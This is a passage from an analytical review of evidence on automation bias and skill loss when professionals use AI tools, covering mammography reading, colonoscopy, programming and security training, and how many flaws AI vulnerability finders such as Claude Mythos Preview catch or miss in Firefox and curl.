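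This result would be alarming if it held up, but it rests on 89 unaided decisions by six people, and the drop amounts to about 13 of those decisions. The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and they call the analysis exploratory. Regression to the mean may also explain some of the drop. People chosen for an unusually good first score tend to do less well the next time, whatever tool they use, because part of the first score was luck. Povyakalo and colleagues replied that a reader's ability score was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity, so choosing readers by ability should not have favoured those who happened to find many cancers that day. This only partly answers the objection, because the six had done better than the rest on the cancers in question.

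The link to missing marks is also weaker than it looks. The researchers found no significant effect of CAD on the best readers, either for cancers it had marked correctly or for those it had not. The original trial team had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

The idea that weaker readers have more to gain has some recent support. Pesapane's opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. This result does not show that specialists do worse with AI, and no later mammography experiment has reproduced the pattern that Povyakalo and colleagues found.

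### What eye tracking adds

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with modern software and recorded where readers looked. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI system, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

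The AI had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers in the set and missed the other 14. Of the 20 cases without cancer, it had put false marks on 14 and left six unmarked. These are the median results for the cases where the AI was wrong:

| AI output | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer (14 cases) | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Put a false mark on a case without cancer (14 cases) | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

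Both differences were statistically significant. A typical reader recalled 10 of the 14 missed cancers when working alone and five or six with the AI. This drop of 32 percentage points is the largest in any of these experiments, and the readers were highly experienced.

The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On falsely marked cases, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that gaze did not change where the AI was right. The researchers concluded that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and therefore missed cancers.

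Pesapane overstates what the eye-tracking data show by using them to explain why readers recalled fewer cancers. Fixations per second fell by about 6%, while the number of cancers recalled fell by almost half. Reduced searching could account for so large a loss only if most of the missing fixations would have landed on the cancer. Readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, in which case their gaze would have changed very little.

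AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Marks take time to check, so the difference does not show that readers hurried through the unmarked cases.

### How far to trust the 32-point drop

Every reader in this experiment worked without AI first, so the effect of the AI is mixed up with anything else that changed over the six weeks. Memory probably doesn't explain the drop, because a reader who remembered a case should have done better the second time. A general reluctance to recall women for more tests is a bigger concern. Working alone, the typical reader had recalled 11 of the 14 women whom the AI would later mark falsely, a very high rate. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have recalled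 fewer of the missed cancers and fewer of the falsely marked women, and both happened.

The gaze data are some evidence against this explanation, because a general change in how people read should also have appeared in the cases where the AI was right. But readers can adopt a stricter standard without changing their eye movements. Having half the readers start with the AI would have avoided this problem.

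The test set was also unlike ordinary screening. Two thirds of the women had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases. Alberdi and colleagues faced the same objection to their test set, and cited a study in which mammogram readers' accuracy under test conditions was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. Frequent errors could bias the result in either direction, because readers who noticed them would have trusted the AI less than usual, and readers who did not would have trusted it more than it deserved. These readers had little experience of working with AI, so the result may not apply to people who have used it daily for a year.

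Even if the 32-point drop is accurate, its effect on a screening programme depends on how many cancers the AI misses. In the notation used earlier for joint sensitivity, the drop is *b* − *u*, and the programme loses (1 − *c*)(*b* − *u*) in sensitivity. An AI that marks 65% of cancers, as in this test set, would lower the programme's sensitivity by 11 points. One that marks 90% would lower it by 3.2 points, which the programme would recover if detection of marked cancers rose by 3.6 points.

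The four experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Tool-missed cancers recalled without the tool | Recalled with the tool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| British CAD trial | 42.9% | 40.6% | Same 50 readers, random order |
| Taplin and colleagues | 37.4% | 30.1% | Same 19 radiologists |
| Alberdi and colleagues, cancers with no marks | 46% | 21% | Different groups of readers |
| Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | Same 10 readers, always without AI first |

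The four studies differ in their tools, cancers and readers, so an average of their figures would not be meaningful. The British trial has the best design of the four, but it included too few missed cancers to rule out a loss of several points. A loss is likely on this evidence, and the result from Taplin and colleagues gives a more cautious estimate of its size than the two largest figures.

### Narrower search with better accuracy

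Radiologists can search less of an image without reading it less accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) also tracked readers' eyes, but they did not fill their set of cases with AI errors. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

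| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

Overall accuracy improved significantly. Here it means the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without cancer. Radiologists took about as long to read, but they covered about a seventh less of the breast and spent significantly more time on the cancer. The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time were not significant.

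In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists, while high scores made them look again. Gommers acknowledged that relying too much on a wrong score could lead radiologists to miss cancers, but considered wrong information relatively unlikely because AI now performs as well as radiologists in several studies.

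These results do not contradict those of Taib and colleagues, because the accuracy figures from Gommers and colleagues combine all 75 cancers and could hide a loss on the ones the AI missed. The experiment gives good grounds for using AI in screening, but it does not show how well radiologists search the areas that the AI leaves unmarked.

### False marks

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers recalled fewer of the falsely marked women with AI than without it, the opposite of what one would expect false marks to do. The marks' scores may explain this. One woman without cancer had three marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area for recall when working alone, but only two did after seeing the AI's output. A reader who is already worried about an area may find a score of 35 reassuring. In that case the AI's output was roughly the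 right advice, and the improvement does not show that readers are good at resisting bad advice. The readers' general reluctance to recall in the second round could also explain the improvement.

Taib and colleagues nevertheless suggested that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They added that this should not increase the number of marks per image, because more marks would slow readers down.

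### Wrong suggestions

Software can also suggest a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal findings to probable cancer. Before giving each rating, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

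| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In this experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. There were no readings without suggestions, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. If these radiologists would have rated 50% correctly on their own, good advice added about 30 points and bad advice took away about 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly, good advice added only about 5 points and bad advice took away about 55. Reports of the experiment often describe the gap as a fall in accuracy, which makes 80% sound like the radiologists' score without suggestions.

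Radiologists at all three levels of experience did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the very experienced ones were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They may have been less inclined to follow the suggestion, or better at rating mammograms. A separate measure of bias supports the first explanation, at least for suggestions that were too high on the scale, which inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow than either of the other groups. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions. Sánchez cautions that a real system would make far fewer errors and that the readings had no consequences, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how much harm it does in practice.

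Two experiments outside mammography include the missing baseline of readings done without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. For the scans on which the AI reported a false aneurysm, 19 of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings were "unremarkable" without AI, but only seven were with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but in this experiment false findings did less harm to the ratings of more experienced readers.

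In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 points among students). As in the sequential CAD studies, participants answered before they saw the AI's output, so the experiment could not show whether using AI makes people less careful in their first look.

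People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Readers may even be more sceptical of a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

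How easily a reader can check the output probably matters more than whether a machine produced it. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check because the reader can look at the marked spot, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the finding that readers dismissed false marks but accepted wrong BI-RADS categories. A report from an AI vulnerability finder resembles both. An analyst can open the line of code it points to, but has to trace the attack through the program to verify the report's account of it.

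## Whether skill declines when the tool is taken away

None of the mammography studies described so far tested for deskilling, which requires measuring readers' unaided performance before and after a period with the tool. This would be hard to do in breast screening. Screening finds cancer in about five of every 1,000 women, so 1,443 unaided readings would include only about seven detected cancers, and missed cancers are often found a year or more later. Clinics that buy the software also tend to leave it on, as American ones did with CAD.

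Colonoscopy avoids most of these problems. A doctor (the endoscopist) guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The endoscopist can remove polyps during the procedure, and a laboratory then identifies them. AI software marks suspected polyps on the live video, and a clinic can switch it off for a day. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Rates of 25% or more are common, so a few hundred procedures give a usable figure. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

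The detection rate falls when endoscopists search less well, but also when fewer of their patients have adenomas. It differs from sensitivity, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the endoscopist missed.

### Unaided colonoscopy after AI arrived in four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a trial at four Polish clinics that installed AI software at the end of 2021. After installation, the software switched on or off depending on the date. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 procedures at each clinic after installation, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

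All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, with the software off. This was a fall of six points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the AI's introduction, compared with before, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

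The detection rate fell at all four clinics. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, whose change could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women would have found about two thirds of those. The rate also fell most at the clinics where it started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged could be regression to the mean.

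Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That describes a change in effort, which could reverse quickly, more than a loss of ability. Lost ability is also less likely because the doctors had used AI so little. The data include 734 procedures with AI, or about 39 per endoscopist, which is very few compared with 28 years of practice, even allowing for others that the analysis left out. In arguing that nothing else had changed over time, the researchers wrote that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, which is also a reason to doubt deskilling.

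Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more benign explanation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall. They called this skill reallocation, and considered it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. If reallocation were the whole explanation, the endoscopists should have found adenomas at least as often with the AI on as they had before it was introduced, because the AI would have covered the part they had given up. But they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before its introduction.

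### Objections to the Polish result

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, raised as a major concern that the patients may have changed along with the endoscopists. After the AI arrived, patients were slightly younger (a median of 59, down from 62) and more of them were men (45%, up from 38%). The larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. Younger patients have fewer, but the age difference is too small to explain the fall in detection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points to lower the overall rate by six points. A three-year change in the median implies a much smaller shift.

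Differences that the researchers could not measure are a bigger problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic procedures rose from 795 in the period before AI to 1,382 in the period after. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the researchers could not fully correct for this because more than a third of the records give no reason for the colonoscopy.

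The heavier caseload may also have led endoscopists to hurry. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Those data would have helped to show whether endoscopists hurried, but not why, because either the caseload or the AI could have shortened withdrawal time.

The results with the AI switched on add to the suspicion that the patients had changed. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms. If the endoscopists were as good as before and their patients were similar, they should have reached about 34% with the AI, but they reached only 25.3%. Either fewer adenomas among the patients or a general decline in the endoscopists' care would explain why the rate was low both with and without AI.

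Budzyń and colleagues also used these figures to question randomised trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI. The same doctors may do both, so if using AI makes their unaided work worse, the trials exaggerate its benefit. In the Polish clinics, AI appeared to add about three percentage points (25.3% with AI against 22.4% without), but the unaided rate had been 28.4% only months earlier. Zhou thought this argument hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

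The study's other outcomes also raised doubts:

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas found per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of human and AI performance, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) say this is hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and only narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not fall at all, but endoscopists found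 only about 90 in total, so the confidence interval allows for a change of nearly half in either direction.

The number of adenomas found per affected patient fits the deskilling explanation less well. An endoscopist who searches less carefully should find fewer adenomas in patients who have several, but this number stayed the same while the detection rate fell. That pattern would be expected if fewer patients had adenomas in the first place. However, the confidence interval for the number per patient extends about 0.35 either way, so a modest decline is possible.

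Zhou also pointed out that the combined detection rate of 25.7% was below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to stronger programmes. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

### A Norwegian trial before, during and after AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before, and six had done more than 1,000. In total, they performed 5,013 colonoscopies in the trial. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist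 found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84). The researchers had expected the gain to last, but there was no clear change from before AI to after it once the analysis accounted for who did the procedures (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The 36.3% in the final phase makes it look as though some of the gain lasted, but three of the seven endoscopists, all with below-average starting rates, performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

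For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio comparing detection after AI with detection before it was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Before AI, they found a polyp of the required size in 304 colonoscopies and did not in the other 771, so the odds were 304/771, or 0.394. Multiplying by the lower limit of 0.76 gives odds of 0.300, which is a detection rate of 0.300/1.300, or 23.1%. The interval therefore excludes a decline to below 23.1%.

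| Odds ratio | Detection rate after AI | Change from 28.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (lower limit) | 23.1% | −5.2 points |
| 0.93 (estimate) | 26.8% | −1.5 points |
| 1.12 (upper limit) | 30.6% | +2.3 points |

The trial therefore excludes, at the 95% level, a fall of more than about five percentage points, or 18% of the starting rate. A fall of three or four points remains possible and would be a serious loss in a screening programme. The same calculation gives a limit of about five points for the inexperienced group.

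These odds ratios do not account for differences between the patients. Among the experienced endoscopists' patients, the share having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% before AI to 8.0% after it. Endoscopists find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change probably explains part of the slight decline.

Chance could account for the disagreement between the Polish and Norwegian studies, although the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside the Norwegian interval and a review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. A simple test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a fall of two to five percentage points from the Norwegian starting rate would be compatible with both studies.

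### Why the two studies do not settle the matter

The two teams measured different things. The Polish figure includes adenomas of any size but excludes sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, while the Norwegian figure includes serrated lesions but excludes all growths under 5 mm. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors' unaided detection also declines most for the smallest adenomas after they have worked with AI, the decline would show up in the Polish figure, but much of it would be missing from the Norwegian one. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland did not change, which fits this explanation, though nobody has tested it.

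The endoscopists' exposure to AI also differed. Those in Poland alternated between days with AI and days without it, while those in Norway used it for one phase and then stopped. Pedersen and colleagues argued that the effect would be stronger in Poland, and that it might fade once AI is permanently removed. Averaging over the last phase in Norway could also have hidden a brief dip at its start. However, the Norwegians had more exposure by number of procedures, since the experienced endoscopists each performed about 180 colonoscopies with AI. Their detection rate did not rise when they had it, which may mean that they never relied on it much and so had little to lose when it was removed.

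Six experienced endoscopists are also too few to represent the profession. Three had higher rates after AI and three had lower ones, but with 100 colonoscopies in each phase, chance alone can move one person's rate by about 12 points. Neither study followed similar endoscopists who never used AI, so neither can separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same months. A study of security analysts would need such a comparison group too.

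A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in design and lasted much longer. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve on procedures without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change. The study covered 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026), far more than the other two studies.

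This makes it unlikely that a steep decline is inevitable, but it does not show that AI did no harm to skill. Endoscopists may improve with three years of practice, which could hide a loss from using AI. Those who did not improve might have improved without it.

Findings also vary in aviation, an older comparison. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite a study in which heavy automation had eroded manual flying skills as well. Skills may therefore decline at different rates, and a change in the ability to spot polyps on a screen may be a poor predictor of changes in other skills.

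### People who learn with the tool from the start

All the Polish and Norwegian endoscopists had learned to find polyps before they used AI in these studies, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why results from such people may be misleading. In industrial control, automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to supervise it and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes skills that operators learn by running the process by hand, and automation removes that practice. The first supervisors manage because they used to be manual operators. Bainbridge reported concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have" (quoted in Happe, Cito and Wachter, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for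 Offensive Security*, 2026).

If Bainbridge was right, a tool can look safe while the people who learned without it are still working. The argument holds only if the automation keeps failing in ways that need a skilled person and trainees have no other way to practise. Employers can provide other practice, for instance by scheduling work with the tool off, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

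In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the inexperienced endoscopists' detection rate while it was on, but they were no better than before once it was off, so it seems to have assisted them without teaching them much. Their colonoscopies in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, which might have been long enough for them to improve even without AI. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after 300 colonoscopies, so the lack of improvement may be normal. Only a comparison with trainees who never had AI could show whether it held them back.

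Shen and Tamkin's trial of programmers, which Anthropic published in January 2026, included that comparison. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 52 developers to learn with or without access to AI. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster, and it later scored 17% lower when working unaided, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer in the AI group did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. Assuming equal group sizes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the harm could be small or very large.

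Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial is good evidence that AI caused the lower scores. But it only tested how well people had learned one unfamiliar programming library. A developer who needs the library again next month may learn what they missed then, and learning with AI throughout a career could have effects that a single test would not show.

Other experiments suggest that the harm is common but depends on the kind of help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports trials with 1,222 participants in which AI assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among participants who asked for solutions instead of hints. However, participants chose what to ask for, so the kind of help may not have caused the difference. Contractor and Reyes's opposite result shows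 that access to an assistant does not always reduce learning.

### One novice learning security with AI

The closest evidence from security is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), which followed a single computer science undergraduate for almost a year. The student had about six years' experience in systems engineering but had taken only one university course in security. The student tried to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program or decode a file to find hidden text. For this, the student used an AI agent that can plan an attack and run hacking tools.

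After some practice challenges, the student attempted five from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared the student's results with those of people who had tried the same challenges and answered a survey.

| Challenge | Student's time, with AI | Average time in the survey | Student's attempts | Average attempts in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 19 | 4.4 |
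| Cyber-Gateway | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 5 | 2.7 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 10 | 5.0 |
| KDF_Dream | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 20 | 2.3 |

Solving four of the five is impressive for a beginner, but the student had access to AI for all of them, so the table does not show what the student could do alone. The evidence of learning is the student's own report that they could handle beginner tasks independently but might still need help with advanced techniques. On CorpoFeed, the student had to calculate a memory offset by hand because the agent failed to use a debugger correctly, which contributed to the seven hours.

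The student co-wrote the paper with the supervisor of the bachelor's thesis on which it was based. Only 29 people answered the survey, and as few as four had tried some of the challenges. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge these limits and ran no significance tests because they studied only one student. A single case can show that a technically experienced newcomer can get this far with AI, but not how most newcomers would do or whether this student would have learned more in a year without AI. The agent mostly ran on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are far weaker than current models, so a student today might have less to do by hand.

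### Entry-level work as a training ground

Bainbridge assumed there would still be a next generation of operators, but Happe and colleagues worry that the security industry may not train one. They argue that junior staff learn the field by scanning for known flaws, sorting incoming reports and reading logs. If AI does all of this work, the industry loses the tasks its future experts would have learned from. It would be left with people who can run powerful agents but don't know enough to correct them when they fail, or to solve problems the agents cannot.

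Happe and colleagues make this argument without giving figures on how many entry-level tasks have disappeared or whether recent entrants are less able than earlier ones. They cite Bainbridge and evidence from medicine, which make the concern reasonable but do not show that it has come true in security.

The effect of automating junior work depends largely on what that work teaches. Someone who spends a year closing duplicate scanner reports may learn little about finding new flaws, and if so, little expertise would be lost by automating the job. But tracing each report through the code may teach a great deal. Employers could also give juniors other practice, including practice with AI. Wachter, who co-wrote both papers, suggests in the study of the novice that AI might shorten part of the apprenticeship by giving beginners an overview of the possible approaches.

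Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills instead of eroding them, as critics had feared. They suggest that generative AI might be different because it can work out the approach as well as do the arithmetic, whereas a calculator leaves the approach to the pupil. An AI vulnerability finder that suggests a flaw, traces the attack and writes the fix leaves a junior analyst with much less to work out.

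## What AI vulnerability finders miss, and how code audit differs from mammography

If analysts lose skill, the harm will depend on how many flaws the tools leave for people to find. AI vulnerability finders improved greatly during 2026 and now find serious flaws in software that experts had examined for decades. However, the published results mostly count the flaws the tools found, which does not show how many they missed.

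### Firefox and curl in 2026

In April 2026 Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser, released version 150 with fixes for 271 security flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the origin of all 423 security flaws that it fixed that month:

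| Source of the finding | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixes in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixes in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's AI system running other models | about 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

In 2025 Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 flaws a month. Some of the newly found flaws were 15 or 20 years old. Another had gone undetected through years of fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash.

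Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but they reported too many nonexistent flaws. The newer system lets the model write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, so it can discard those it cannot reproduce. Mozilla runs many copies at once, each searching one file.

The curl project, which maintains a free program and software library for transferring data with perhaps 30 billion installations, had a similar experience as a recipient of vulnerability reports. During 2025 people sent it so many false AI-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. The reports then improved. In April the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that it was again confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the surge in false reports (Stenberg 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). By late May it was receiving more than one report a day,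 four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). In the autumn Stenberg wrote that invented flaws had practically disappeared from the reports, and that every one of the hundreds received in recent months had involved AI.

Sorting these reports still takes a lot of human judgement. In November a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided three were not bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Few reports were confirmed partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

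An Anthropic researcher had already used the same service in September to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. The curl project rated this flaw high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021.

### Why a count does not show what is left

The 271 flaws found in Firefox could be most of the flaws that were there or only a small part. They would be 90% of the total if Firefox had contained 300 flaws of the kinds Mozilla was looking for, but only 9% if it had contained 3,000. Mozilla says only that it has not found them all yet.

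The 41 flaws that outsiders reported don't show how many the AI missed either. Mozilla might have found some of them a week later, and the outsiders may have used AI too. Mozilla and outsiders find the same flaws often enough that Mozilla now reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a flaw before an outsider can claim a reward for it.

Researchers can measure sensitivity on code with known flaws. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models 187 pairs of short C and C++ functions, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. One DeepSeek model flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions. Another flagged 78% but correctly cleared only 36% of the repaired ones, so much of its higher sensitivity came from flagging most functions, whether vulnerable or repaired.

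These figures probably understate what current tools can do. The models saw one function at a time and could not run any code, whereas Mozilla's system can read more code and run tests. According to Happe and colleagues, the security firm XBOW reported a higher figure, with its agent succeeding on up to 84.62% of the tasks in XBOW's own benchmark. Those tasks involve breaking into systems that XBOW chose, so the result may not carry over to finding every flaw in a large program.

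### What one scan of curl left behind

In May 2026 the curl project received the results of a Claude Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of code. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The scan also reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors in how a program manages its memory.

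Seven weeks later curl published eighteen vulnerabilities, a record for one release. At least ten of them had been present in version 8.20.0, which came out about a week before the scan results arrived. Several were in areas that the scan report listed as covered. The table combines that list with curl's vulnerability records (2026):

| Vulnerability | In curl since version | Area listed as covered |
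|---|---|---|
| curl reused a connection after the user had changed the client-certificate settings | 7.7 | Connection reuse |
| curl sent login data meant for one host to another | 7.10.6 | All authentication mechanisms |
| curl used memory that it had already released | 7.88.0 | HTTP/2 |
| curl could send data before rejecting a server's invalid certificate | 8.11.0 | HTTP/3 |

curl credits all four to other finders. The oldest had been in the code for 25 years, as Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, noted. The third is a memory-safety flaw, although the project rated it low severity and curl says that it affects only programs using an extremely rare option.

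If the scanned code contained all eighteen vulnerabilities, including the one the scan found, the scan caught about 6% of them. The true share could be higher, because curl may have fixed some before the scan or introduced others afterward. Somebody else ran this single scan for the project, and Stenberg presumed that it had a high reporting threshold, which would mean fewer false positives but more misses. The result is therefore weak evidence of the best the model could do, but it shows why an analyst should not treat "covered, nothing found" as a clean result.

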